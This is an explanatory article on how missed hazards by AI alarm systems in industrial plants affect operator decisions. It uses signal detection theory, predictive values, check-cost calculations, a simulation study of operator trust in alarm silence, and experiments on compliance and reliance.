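# Missed Targets in AI Alerting: How Undetected Hazards Change Operators' Decisions When an Accident Is Possible

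## What is a missed target, and why does every AI alarm have some?

An AI alerting system is software, usually machine-learned, that watches readings or camera images from a hazardous process and warns a human operator of danger. A missed target, or miss, is a real hazard for which the system gives no alert. Suppose one of these systems monitors a large gas compressor. A shaft bearing has begun to crack, and vibration has risen slightly but is still within the range the software treats as normal. No alert appears, so the operator leaves the compressor running, and some hours later the bearing seizes. Statisticians call this error a false negative or a Type II error. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Venger and Dozortsev, 2023) uses the term "missed target" in a mathematical model of operators who receive AI warnings about dangerous processes.

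Something similar happened on the Porto metro in 2022. *The MetroPT dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) contains six months of sensor records from the air compressor on the roof of one train. From noon on 30 May, the oil temperature followed an irregular pattern because the compressor was leaking oil. The train's hardware had no oil warning for the driver. The leak badly damaged the compressor's motor, the air pressure fell, and the train had to be taken off the tracks. This was a missing alarm rather than an AI error, but the driver was in the same position as in the bearing example, because the readings showed signs of a hazard and no warning came.

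### The operator's job and the software's

The operator supervises the process and, in Venger and Dozortsev's scheme, can continue, check or stop at any moment. Stopping a refinery unit is expensive. Checking, by looking at the raw readings or sending someone to the machine, costs much less but takes time. Continuing costs nothing unless there is a hazard.

Conventional alarms help with this choice by comparing single readings with fixed limits. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical processes with AI agents, shows how such alarms fit into a plant's defences. When a reading crosses its limit, the alarm alerts the operator but does not correct the problem. If the process keeps deteriorating, an interlock (a device that automatically blocks or shuts down equipment) acts, and eventually the plant stops. The designers set the alarm limit ahead of the protective limits to give the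 operator some time to act.

Veloso and colleagues note that fixed limits typically miss compressor failures like those in Porto, which developers hope machine learning will detect. By 2026, AI was used for failure prediction on a large scale and fairly routinely. Equinor (2026), the Norwegian energy company, uses it to monitor more than 700 rotating machines with 24,000 sensors, relying mainly on what it calls "traditional" machine learning rather than chatbots or agents.

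At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, software from the automation company Honeywell predicts dips in the steam pressure of the coker, a unit that cracks heavy oil with heat. A dip can trip a compressor and shut the unit down. The trade-press article *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (Control Global, 2025) reports that the software predicted five dips an average of 12 minutes ahead, which gave operators time to switch off less important equipment. A later article, *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (Control Global, 2026), adds that operators had acted on at least two alerts. Neither article gives the number of dips that came without an alert, so readers can't calculate what share the software caught.

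Other systems look for anything unusual instead of predicting a particular failure, and some analyze images. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, describes AI vision that looks for leaks at remote sites with few staff. MIT describes a start-up, NZeroC AI, whose software raises alerts from a plant's cameras. According to that description, one or two people at a typical heavy-industrial plant monitor the feeds from two hundred cameras.

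Companies have been slower to let AI advise on control-room decisions. Jan Tore Ludvigsen, Equinor's head of organisational safety and human factors, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *AI on human terms* that the company had tested an AI control-room assistant with operators in a simulator and dropped it because its decisions were not reliable enough.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

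In any monitored hour, the system either gives an alert or stays silent. If there is a hazard, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is no hazard, an alert is a false alarm (a false positive, or Type I error) and silence is correct.

The rule for counting these outcomes can make a system look better than it is. Under the rule that Veloso and colleagues give for the Porto data, a prediction counts as correct if the predicted period of failure overlaps with the real one. But the metro company needs at least two hours' notice to take a train out of service safely. An alert ten minutes before the breakdown would therefore count as correct, even though it came too late to be of much use.

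Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, explains why no alarm setting eliminates both missed targets and false alarms. The software reduces its inputs to one score for how abnormal the process looks. In many current systems, a neural network learns to reproduce the readings of healthy equipment, and the score is the size of its error on the present readings. Developers work this way because they have few faults to learn from. The Porto record, for example, has almost eleven million readings and three failures. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) treats this shortage of faults as inherent to the field.

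Load, weather and sensor noise change the score of healthy equipment from hour to hour, so the scores from normal hours form a bell-shaped distribution. Scores from hours with a hazard form another distribution with a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the system's discriminability, written d′. In practice the two distributions overlap, so no threshold, the score at which the system gives an alert, can separate them without errors. A score in the overlap may come from a normal hour with unusual noise or from a hazard with mild symptoms, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

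If both curves have the same spread, two formulas describe the whole situation. Let t be the threshold, in standard deviations above the normal average, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then

hit rate = Φ(d′ − t)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

Raising t lowers both rates, so the system gives fewer false alarms but misses more hazards, and lowering t does the reverse. The only way to reduce both errors together is to increase d′, with better sensors or a better model.

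### Ten hazards in 10,000 hours

Suppose an AI system monitors 10,000 hours, ten of which contain a hazard, a base rate of one in a thousand. The system has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. That false-alarm rate is respectable. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports one false alarm in 20 tests of an AI agent on mostly healthy machine signals and describes this as significantly better than existing systems, though it warns that longer runs on healthy data would raise the rate.

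The ten hazards yield 8 hits and 2 misses. The 9,990 normal hours yield about 500 false alarms and 9,490 correct silences. Two probabilities matter to the person in the control room. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that there is a hazard, given an alert:

PPV = 8 / (8 + 500) ≈ 1.6%

The negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that there is no hazard, given silence:

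NPV = 9,490 / (9,490 + 2) ≈ 99.98%

So silence is almost always right, yet the system misses one hazard in five. Both figures come from the same two misses, but one is out of 9,492 silent hours and the other is out of ten hazards. When hazards are rare, the NPV is a poor guide to the quality of an alarm, because even if this system were unplugged, its silence would still be right in 99.9% of hours.

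Plain accuracy has the same defect. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, a study of bearing fault diagnosis, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) point out that a program that always answers "no fault" is more accurate the rarer faults are.

A hit rate of 80% with a false-alarm rate of 5% implies a d′ of about 2.5. In the table, the system and the ten hazards are the same, and only the threshold changes.

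| Threshold (standard deviations above normal) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hazards missed, of 10 | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 95% | 20% | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 99.99% |
| 1.64 | 80% | 5% | 2 | 500 | 1.6% | 99.98% |
| 2.33 | 56% | 1% | 4.4 | 100 | 5.3% | 99.96% |
| 3.09 | 27% | 0.1% | 7.3 | 10 | 21% | 99.93% |

Reducing misses from two to half a miss (one in every 20,000 hours) adds 1,500 false alarms. Limiting false alarms to ten means the system will miss seven hazards in ten. The NPV changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point across all four rows.

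### Why designers lean towards false alarms, and how far they can

Designers usually choose a low threshold where an accident is possible. Vieira and colleagues state the common reason, that a missed detection in industrial maintenance costs significantly more than a false alarm. In the example, if only these two errors have costs, the setting with 80% hits and 5% false alarms is best when a miss costs about 370 times as much as a false alarm. The setting with 95% hits and 20% false alarms is best when a miss costs about 2,700 times as much. A ratio in the thousands is easy to justify if a miss could lead to an explosion and a false alarm only sends someone to check the compressor.

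If a plant had 24,000 sensors, each with its own hourly test and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the control room would receive 1,200 false alarms an hour. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers an extreme case, a data centre in orbit with 100,000 sensor channels, each tested once per second. That makes 8.64 billion tests a day. To limit chance false alerts to one every ten days, each test needs a threshold of about 6.8 standard deviations, and the paper warns that slowly developing faults then become hard to detect. By its formulas, a fault that shifts a reading by even as much as five standard deviations would set off any single test less than 4% of the time. The paper proposes accumulating evidence, for instance by looking at how long a deviation lasts, how fast it grows and whether related sensors deviate together. In the terms of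 the theory, this raises d′ instead of moving the threshold.

False alarms also do more harm when each one interrupts the work. *RESCUE* (2026) tested failure monitors on robots rather than plants, using a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms. On fresh trials, the false-alarm rate was about 7% with both robot-control models, but the monitor caught 88% of failures with one model and 52% with the other. A threshold that roughly fixes the false-alarm rate therefore does not determine the miss rate. For the interventions to be worthwhile, the false-alarm rate would have had to be about 1% with the first model and under 0.5% with the second.

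So the preference for low thresholds is sound when misses do great harm and checks take little effort, but a designer can't simply assume both. It also depends on operators responding to the five-hundredth false alarm as carefully as to the first. Researchers disagree about whether false alarms are still less harmful than misses when operators don't.

### Where misses come from

Some misses occur because the evidence is too weak to reach the alarm's threshold. Signal detection theory describes this kind of miss, and the cracked bearing is an example. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, explain how this happens in chemical plants. Most methods build a single model of normal behaviour, and its boundary has to be wide enough to cover every operating condition the plant has run under, such as different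 loads, feeds and temperatures. Sudden faults of moderate size then fall inside the boundary, and gradual ones, such as a catalyst losing its activity or a sensor drifting, cross it only when it is too late for early action. They propose a separate, tighter model for each operating condition but have not yet tested this.

Researchers tested a detector on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant used as a benchmark since the 1990s. It has 52 variables and 20 types of fault, three of which (numbers 3, 9 and 15) researchers widely regard as undetectable. Number 15, for example, is a sticking valve that leaves hardly any trace in the readings. For a fault like that, the distributions with and without the fault overlap almost completely, so a lower threshold would add false alarms about as fast as it added hits.

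Other misses come from conditions that were absent from the training data. The symptoms may be strong, but the model has never learned to recognise them. Venger and Dozortsev report that operators are reluctant to use AI partly because it can behave unpredictably in situations its training did not cover. In bearing diagnosis, Vieira and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 40–60% when researchers tested their models on bearings or fault sizes left out of the training. The models had learned to recognise individual bearings along with their faults. Accuracy counts misses together with other mistakes, so these figures are not hit rates. A review of work from 2008 to 2020 found that 40 of the 41 studies using the field's most popular dataset had made the mistake of testing models on bearings already used in training. An operator who reads that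 a bearing monitor is 99% accurate should therefore check whether the developer tested it on new bearings.

The Port Arthur pilot had a milder form of the problem. Its engineers found that the predictions left out severe weather and equipment failures in connected units, and they want to add both. A model that predicted the level in the coke drums reached 75% accuracy, but the refinery stopped using it because when to switch drums also depends on conditions the model didn't cover. People noticed that limit, but when a plant changes its feedstock or replaces a machine, the hit rate from the acceptance test may no longer apply, with no visible sign of the change.

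A monitor or sensor can also fail without anyone noticing. Until someone does, the hit rate is zero, whatever the threshold and however good the model. In the Porto installation, a dead channel could easily look healthy. When the train enters a tunnel and loses the satellite signal, the recording system writes its position as an ordinary zero. The oil-level channel reads one when the oil is low and zero when it is not, so a sensor stuck at zero would look the same as a working sensor on a full tank. The data reach the server over a mobile network every five minutes, and if that link broke, software that only reacts to bad readings would raise no alarm. Engineers can guard against all of these failures, for example with a regular signal that confirms the monitor is working, but someone has to build the safeguard and watch it.

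To the operator, these cases all look like a normal hour, but they need different remedies. Moving the threshold helps only with weak evidence. Unfamiliar conditions need new training data, or a person who knows that the model does not cover them, and a dead sensor needs maintenance.

### Why operators seldom hear about misses

An operator who checks a false alarm finds nothing and remembers the wasted effort. A miss produces no alert, so the operator learns of it only if the hazard later becomes visible some other way, and often it doesn't. A mechanic may replace a cracked bearing at a scheduled overhaul without telling the control room. An interlock may step in first, and the shutdown then goes into the log as a trip rather than a failure of the AI. The fault may also go away. In March 2022 a valve on the Porto train malfunctioned and the air pressure dropped sharply for about two hours,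 then the valve recovered while the train stayed in service. A low-pressure warning did reach the driver that day, but without it the driver might never have known about the fault.

The rarity of hazards makes this worse. An operator who works 2,000 hours a year would take five years to work the example's 10,000 hours. The operator would see about a hundred false alarms each year, but would learn of at most two misses in all five years. No one can form a reliable impression of the hit rate from so few hazards. Even if the engineers who maintain the system knew of all ten hazards and saw that it had caught eight, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate would run from about 44% to 97%.

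The imbalance matters because operators respond to an alarm in two ways, and each should depend on a different error. In 2004 the psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alert as if the hazard were real, from reliance, which is treating silence as a sign that all is well and so not checking. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, add that people often accept silence without making a decision about it. Reliance is harder to observe than compliance because it consists of things the operator did not do, rather than actions such as a phone call or a shutdown.

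Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, measure compliance and reliance as changes in how much evidence a person needs before declaring a threat. The baseline is the person's threshold without an alarm system. Compliance is how far this threshold drops after an alert, and reliance is how far it rises when the system indicates no threat. According to Meyer's analysis, a rational operator's compliance depends only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV, but in the 2012 experiment with sixty students, false alarms also weakened reliance.

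By that standard, the operator in the example has good reason to doubt any single alert but to trust that a silent hour is safe. Each silent hour still carries about a 1 in 4,700 chance that a hazard is present. Whether the operator can accept that risk without checking depends on how much effort a check takes and how bad the accident would be.

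## How should an operator act while the alarm is silent?

The risk in a silent hour follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let p be the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. An hour is both hazardous and silent with probability p(1 − H), and both normal and silent with probability (1 − p)(1 − F). Therefore

P(hazard | silence) = p(1 − H) / [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

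For the system in the 10,000-hour example, with a base rate of 0.1%, 80% hits and 5% false alarms, this is 0.0002 / (0.0002 + 0.949), which gives the 1 in 4,700 mentioned earlier. The same rule is easier to use with odds:

odds of a hazard after silence = odds before × (1 − H) / (1 − F)

The last fraction is 0.20 / 0.95, so silence divides the odds of a hazard by only 4.75. The rest of the operator's safety comes from hazards being rare. If a new feedstock made hazards ten times as common, the risk in a silent hour would rise to about 1 in 470 without any visible change in the alarm.

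### When a check pays

A check costs something every time, and it helps only if there is a hazard and the operator finds it. It is worth making when

P(hazard | silence) × loss × chance that the check finds the hazard > cost of the check

Suppose each missed hazard causes an accident costing $10 million, and a check costs $500. With two missed hazards in 9,492 silent hours, the expected loss is about $2,100 per silent hour. A check therefore pays for itself if it has more than about a 24% chance of finding a hazard when one is present.

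The required share depends heavily on where the designers set the alarm's threshold. This table uses the four settings from the earlier example.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Risk in a silent hour | A $500 check pays if it finds more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 1 in 16,000 | 80% of hazards |
| 80% | 5% | 1 in 4,700 | 24% |
| 56% | 1% | 1 in 2,300 | 11% |
| 27% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,400 | 7% |
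| No alarm | – | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

The operator should act differently under these settings, even though their NPVs are almost identical. With the most sensitive setting, only a very good check is worth $500, while with the least sensitive, the operator should check almost as readily as if there were no alarm.

Strictly, the loss in the rule should be the loss that a successful check avoids. If shutting down costs $200,000, finding the hazard saves $9.8 million instead of $10 million, which hardly changes the result. The chance of finding the hazard needs more care, because it must apply to hazards that the AI has already missed. An operator who looks at the same vibration trend that the software classed as normal may well class it as normal too. Someone who walks to the compressor and listens to the bearing has separate evidence. A check that finds half of all hazards but only 15% of the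 missed ones would not be worth $500 here, so the operator would need a different check.

### Continue, check or stop

Doctors face a similar choice when they can leave a patient untreated, order a test or start treatment at once. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out a general rule for this choice, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) applies it to tuberculosis. Without a test, the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above the threshold at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. A test replaces this threshold with two. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests and follows the result in between.

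In the compressor example, where a shutdown costs $200,000, an operator with no way to check for a hazard should stop when its probability exceeds 2%. If a $500 check finds 80% of hazards and never reports one that isn't there, the operator should continue without checking below a probability of about 1 in 16,000, stop at once above about 9%, and check in between. The probability is 0.02% in a silent hour and 1.6% in an hour with an alert, so at these costs the operator should check in both cases.

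The lower limit in this example comes entirely from the cost of the check. De Rooij and colleagues leave that cost out of their formulas, but they warn that a costly or harmful test may not be worthwhile even when the probability lies between the two thresholds. This matters for plants where a check means sending a person into a dangerous area.

Operators also have their own evidence. One measure of a reading's strength as evidence is how many times as common it is in hazardous hours as in normal ones. If a slight rise in bearing temperature is five times as common in hazardous hours, observing it cancels the effect of the silence and returns the risk to about 1 in 1,000.

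Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, derive how much the state of the alarm should change the strength of evidence an operator requires. In the example, the operator should require 4.75 times stronger evidence when the alarm is silent than with no alarm installed, and 16 times weaker evidence after an alert. An immediate shutdown would therefore require readings that are about 76 times stronger evidence of a hazard in a silent hour than in an hour with an alert. The size of these changes depends only on the alarm's error rates. The cost of an accident and the operator's own skill affect only how much evidence is required with no alarm installed. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, obtain the same rule by replacing the base rate in the operator's calculation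 with the probability of a hazard given that the alarm has sounded or is silent.

Meyer and Kuchar also calculated what happens when people shift by the wrong amount. They measure trust as the actual shift divided by the best shift. If the alarm is worse than the operator at telling hazards from safe conditions, too much trust can make the pair perform worse than the operator alone, while too little only loses the alarm's benefit. If the alarm is much better than the operator, the greater danger is too little trust, which makes the pair perform worse than the alarm alone. Their analysis assumes that the operator's evidence is independent of the alarm's, but they expect the two to overlap in practice, which would reduce the benefit of combining them. In most of the experiments they review, people shifted less than they should have when the alarm was informative.

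### How long to keep looking

The analysis so far has assumed that a check takes a fixed amount of effort and has a fixed chance of success. In practice an operator can glance at a trend for ten seconds or study it for half an hour. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses the mathematics of search to analyse this choice for people who check documents drafted by AI. Lijo assumes that the time needed to find an error, if there is one, follows an exponential distribution, as it would if the checker had the same chance of spotting it in every minute.

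The same argument applies when the alarm is silent. Suppose that finding a missed hazard takes five minutes on average and that each minute of checking costs $100. If there is a hazard, one more minute has about a one-in-five chance of finding it. That minute is worth $100 as long as the remaining probability of a hazard exceeds 1 in 20,000, because $10 million × 1/5 × 1/20,000 = $100. The probability starts at 1 in 4,700 and falls with each minute of checking that finds nothing. Under the exponential assumption, it reaches 1 in 20,000 after about seven minutes, and the operator should then stop looking.

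The operator should look for 11 minutes with the alarm that catches only 56% of hazards, and for about one minute with the one that catches 95%. In all these cases the risk left at the end is the same 1 in 20,000. A better alarm therefore saves the operator time but doesn't lower the remaining risk in a silent hour, until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making checks quicker does lower that risk. Lijo warns that the exact result depends on the exponential assumption, and with other search curves the remaining risk varies with the quality of the AI.

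Checking for the right length of time also depends on the operator knowing the true risk. An operator who believes the risk is 1 in 47,000, ten times smaller than it is, will not check at all. That saves about $720 of checking in each silent hour but adds about $1,600 in expected accident losses, a net cost of about $890. An operator who believes the risk is ten times larger than it is will check for about 11 minutes too long, at a net cost of about $700. The two mistakes are nearly equally bad here because the true risk is only about four times the break-even level. When the true risk is more than ten times that level, Lijo's formulas show that underestimating it tenfold costs almost five times as much as overestimating it tenfold.

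Lijo tested the prediction about over-trust on an AI reviewer, so the result does not transfer directly to people. When Lijo's instructions understated the drafting AI's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

Operators can't learn from their own experience that checks are unnecessary. To be 95% confident that the risk in a silent hour is below 1 in 20,000, an operator would have to thoroughly check about 60,000 silent hours in a row (30 years of work) and find no hazard. The evidence for skipping checks has to come from somewhere else, such as pooled records from many similar machines.

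### A simulated process with a fallible AI

These calculations treat each hour as separate from the last. A real process drifts, and the operator usually has a rough idea of how close it is to danger. Venger and Dozortsev's 2023 simulation includes both features. It models a process, an AI that predicts it, and an operator who follows fixed rules.

The process is a single number, X, which starts at 50 and changes at random. An accident happens if it exceeds 100. At each step

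Xᵢ = max(0, 0.99 × Xᵢ₋₁ + b × zᵢ)

where zᵢ is a random draw from a standard bell curve. The factor 0.99 means that X mostly stays near its last value, with a slight pull towards zero. The constant b sets the typical size of the random jumps, so a larger b makes threats more frequent and more sudden.

The AI has the true values of X for the next two steps and is supposed to give an alert if either exceeds 100. Venger and Dozortsev add errors with a random draw at each step. Regardless of these values, the AI gives an alert in 30% of steps and, in the scenario with missed targets, stays silent in another 20%. It also never gives alerts in two successive steps.

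The 20% figure overstates how often a threat goes completely unannounced. Because the AI looks two steps ahead, it normally has two chances to raise an alert about an approaching accident, and it would miss both only 4% of the time. If an earlier false alarm keeps it silent on one of those steps, that rate rises back to 20%.

The operator can't see X exactly. At each step the operator sees a range of values that contains X and uses the midpoint of that range as an estimate. A constant k controls the accuracy of this estimate, which is off by at most 2.5 points when k is 1 and 12.5 points when k is 5.

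After an alert, the operator compares the estimate with two personal thresholds, a lower one for checking and a higher one for stopping. The operator dismisses the alert and continues if the estimate is at or below the checking threshold, stops the process if it is above the stopping threshold, and otherwise checks. A stopped process restarts from 50. Venger and Dozortsev link the two thresholds to two sides of an anxious temperament. People with more "apprehension", meaning they accept only a smaller probability of disaster, have a lower stopping threshold. People with more "doubt" about their own assessment have a lower checking threshold.

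A check in this model means letting the process run one more step, slowly enough that the operator can still stop it afterwards, and then looking again. The operator may not check twice in a row. If the new estimate is above the checking threshold, the operator stops the process. In one of the paper's examples, the checking threshold is 60 and the stopping threshold is 75. An alert comes with the estimate at 63.6, so the operator checks. The next estimate is 74.0, and the operator stops the process even though this is still below the stopping threshold.

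### What trust in silence does to one decision

The parameter h, between 0 and 1, is the operator's confidence that the AI has no missed targets. It matters only while the AI is silent, when it raises both thresholds towards the accident level:

threshold under silence = threshold after an alert + h × (100 − threshold after an alert)

For example, an operator might have a checking threshold of 60 and a stopping threshold of 80, and perceive the process at 85. With h = 0.5, silence raises the checking threshold to 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 80 and the stopping threshold to 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 90.

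| Situation | Operator checks above | Operator stops above | Decision at 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 60 | 80 | Stop |
| Silence, h = 0 | 60 | 80 | Stop |
| Silence, h = 0.5 | 80 | 90 | Check |
| Silence, h = 1 | 100 | 100 | Continue |

The process is in the same state in all four rows. An operator with h = 0 acts as if there had been an alert. An operator with h = 1 never checks or stops without an alert, however bad the readings look.

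Venger and Dozortsev point out that trusting an alert is the safe choice in their setting, whereas much research on trust in automation treats trust as risky. Trusting silence is risky, as in that research. A single measure of "trust in the AI" would not capture this difference, because the same person can stop the process at every alert and still never look at it between alerts.

### The scenario without missed targets

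Venger and Dozortsev ran each combination of settings 200 times, with 1,000 steps per run. They gave the operator 100 points for continuing after a false alarm and 300 for stopping ahead of a real threat that the AI had missed. They deducted 200 points for each shutdown and 1 or 50 for each check, depending on the scenario. They deducted nothing for an accident, but accepted only strategies with at most 0.05 accidents per 1,000 steps. They concede that this rate would be unacceptable in a real plant, and justify it by saying that the model represents emergencies that trainees practise repeatedly on a simulator.

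In the first scenario, threats were fairly rare, at 1.41 per 1,000 steps (b = 7), and the operator perceived the process accurately (k = 1). The AI missed no targets, and the operator was fully confident of that (h = 1). This confidence was correct, because with a 100% hit rate, Bayes' rule gives zero probability of a hazard while the alarm is silent.

The best-scoring strategy within the accident limit was bold, with a checking threshold of 75 and a stopping threshold of 85. It scored 20,242 points with 0.050 accidents per 1,000 steps. With both thresholds at 75, the score was 19,903 and the accident rate was 0.015. The bold strategy is "optimal" only because accidents don't enter the score. It earned less than 2% more points and had more than three times as many accidents.

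Most of the points came from dismissing false alarms. With a random alert in 30% of steps and none in the step after an alert, the AI gives about 230 alerts per run, so an operator who correctly dismissed nearly all of them would earn up to 23,000 points. The false-alarm rate is deliberately high because trainees need practice at recognising false alarms. But no plant rewards its operators this way, and a different scoring system could favour a different strategy.

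When Venger and Dozortsev asked for more safety, their solution became more cautious. With both thresholds at 70, there were two accidents in 400 runs (0.005 per 1,000 steps), compared with none in 400 runs with thresholds of 65 and 90.

### The scenario with missed targets

In the second scenario, threats were more frequent, at 2.64 per 1,000 steps (b = 10), the operator's perception was poorer (k = 5), and the AI missed some targets. With h = 1, none of the tested strategies met the accident limit. Even with both thresholds at 55, the most cautious setting, there were 0.11 accidents per 1,000 steps, more than twice the limit. The thresholds couldn't help, because at h = 1 the operator uses them only after an alert.

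When h was lowered to 0.40, several strategies met the limit. The table shows the results for five of them, with the thresholds under silence calculated from the formula.

| Checks / stops above, after an alert | Checks / stops above, under silence | Accidents per 1,000 steps | Score, checks cost 1 | Score, checks cost 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 / 55 | 73 / 73 | 0.000 | 11,293 | 11,293 |
| 55 / 70 | 73 / 82 | 0.015 | 14,628 | 13,151 |
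| 60 / 60 | 76 / 76 | 0.015 | 13,914 | 13,914 |
| 60 / 70 | 76 / 82 | 0.030 | 15,955 | 15,017 |
| 65 / 65 | 79 / 79 | 0.020 | 15,678 | 15,678 |

The first row tests the effect of trust directly, because it differs from the run with h = 1 only in h; the thresholds, the process, the AI and the operator's perception are the same. The operator who fully trusted the silence (h = 1) had 0.11 accidents per 1,000 steps, or about 22 in 200 runs, while the operator with h = 0.40 had none. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Within the model, excessive trust in silence causes accidents that no amount of caution about alerts can prevent.

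The accident rates for the last two strategies, 0.030 and 0.020, correspond to six and four accidents in 200 runs, so we can't tell from the table which strategy is safer. Even the limit of 0.05 corresponds to only ten accidents.

### How the price of a check changes the best strategy

When each check deducts 1 point, the strategy with thresholds of 60 and 70 scores highest among those that meet the limit. When each check deducts 50 points, the best strategy has both thresholds at 65, so the operator never checks and stops earlier. Raising the deduction from 1 to 50 points lowered the score of the strategy with thresholds of 60 and 70 by 938 points, which implies about 19 checks in each run of 1,000 steps. At that frequency, checking is no longer worthwhile once each check deducts more than about 15 points, compared with 200 for a shutdown.

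The advantage of checking when the penalty for it is small is less certain than the paper implies. Venger and Dozortsev report that the 60 / 70 strategy beats every other acceptable one at p < 0.001. Its lead over the strategy without checks is 277 points, which is only about 1.6 standard errors given their published standard deviations and 200 runs per strategy. An ordinary two-sample test would not find that significant. The opposite result, that checking does worse than not checking when the penalty is 50, is significant at about 3.6 standard errors.

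Checking can also be dangerous. Raising the stopping threshold from 65 to 70 while keeping the checking threshold at 65 increased accidents from 0.020 to 0.105 per 1,000 steps. This may be because, under the model's rules, a check delays the shutdown by one step while the process keeps moving, and the operator's estimate may be as much as 12.5 points too low. A process estimated at 81 may really be at 93, and one ordinary jump can take it past 100. The simple rule for checking leaves out the risk from this delay, which is negligible for a bearing that takes weeks to fail but decisive for a pressure that rises in seconds.

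### How far the results apply to real operators

The simulated operators apply fixed rules, so the study can show which rules work well in the simulated process, but not which ones people use. The two scenarios differ in missed targets, threat frequency and the accuracy of the operator's perception, and the operator's trust changes too, so comparing them can't show how much harm the missed targets did. Measuring that harm would require repeating the second scenario without the misses and with everything else unchanged, and the paper reports no such run.

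The paper gives results for only two values of h in this scenario, so another value might have done better, and 0.40 should not be read as a recommended level of trust. The formula for h is also a convenient assumption with no connection to the AI's actual miss rate. Bayes' rule provides that connection. In the second scenario, with 80% hits and 30% false alarms at each step, silence should divide the odds of a threat by 3.5. This justifies being somewhat bolder when the AI is silent, but the reduction is nowhere near enough to justify ignoring the readings.

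Venger and Dozortsev's 2023 paper contains no human data, but it describes an experiment with human subjects as the next stage of their work. They plan to estimate each person's "apprehension" and "doubt" from the process states in which the person continues, checks or stops. They also want to test whether people keep to one strategy and whether simulator training can change it when the process or the AI changes.

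Evidence from medicine suggests that personal thresholds may differ greatly from calculated ones. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, calculations from expected harms and benefits generally put the threshold for treating tuberculosis at about 2–3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. One explanation is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause by treating a healthy patient than to harm they allow by leaving a sick one untreated. An operator may feel the same way about an unnecessary shutdown, which everyone at the plant will notice. In another reviewed study, doctors in South Africa considered hypothetical patients who also had HIV. Their implied threshold was about 80% for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one. The doctors were far more willing to act when the patient already looked ill, but an operator often sees no such sign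 of a hazard the AI has missed.

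## What do operators do when they know the alarm misses events?

In experiments, people who know that an alarm misses events check the raw data more often to catch them. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes how, as an alarm's miss rate rises, people rely less on its silence and watch the raw data more closely. This leaves less time and attention for their other tasks, which they then perform worse.

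Missed events may therefore hurt the operator's performance on a different task from the one the alarm supports. Suppose the compressor operator is also starting up a second unit. If they doubt the compressor alarm, they may keep the compressor safe but open a valve on the second unit too late. An engineer who judged the alarm only by compressor faults that nobody caught would not notice the delay.

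Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled experiments in which people did two tasks at once, with an alarm for one of them. People checked more often during silence when the silence was less trustworthy. The regression coefficient was −0.90 for the effect of negative predictive value (NPV) on checks during silence, and −0.52 for the effect of positive predictive value (PPV) on checks after an alert. This suggests that people adjust more to misses than to false alarms, although the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.08).

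People can adjust in this way only if they can see the raw data. Schuler describes a study in which Manzey and colleagues (2014) varied the NPV from 98% down to 41% in a simulated chemical-plant control room. Without the raw data, some participants at every level went along with almost every silence, and 41% was the only level at which anyone disregarded nearly all of them. With the raw data, participants responded more to differences in how trustworthy the silence was.

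### Drone pilots with an alarm that misses failures

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) ran two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and monitored gauges for system failures. The alarm helped only with the gauges, which had green and red zones and took little thought to read. The experiments compared people who had no alarm or a perfect one with people whose alarm missed about a third of failures or gave many false alarms. Participants with the miss-prone alarm did worse at their other tasks, while those with the false-alarm-prone alarm did worse at dealing with the failures themselves.

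Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) calculated the size of these losses in *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The miss-prone alarm lowered performance by 0.43 standard deviations on one measure and 0.68 on another, compared with no alarm. Only the larger difference was statistically significant. With a better alarm, which caught 89% of failures and gave few false alarms, neither measure was significantly worse than with no alarm.

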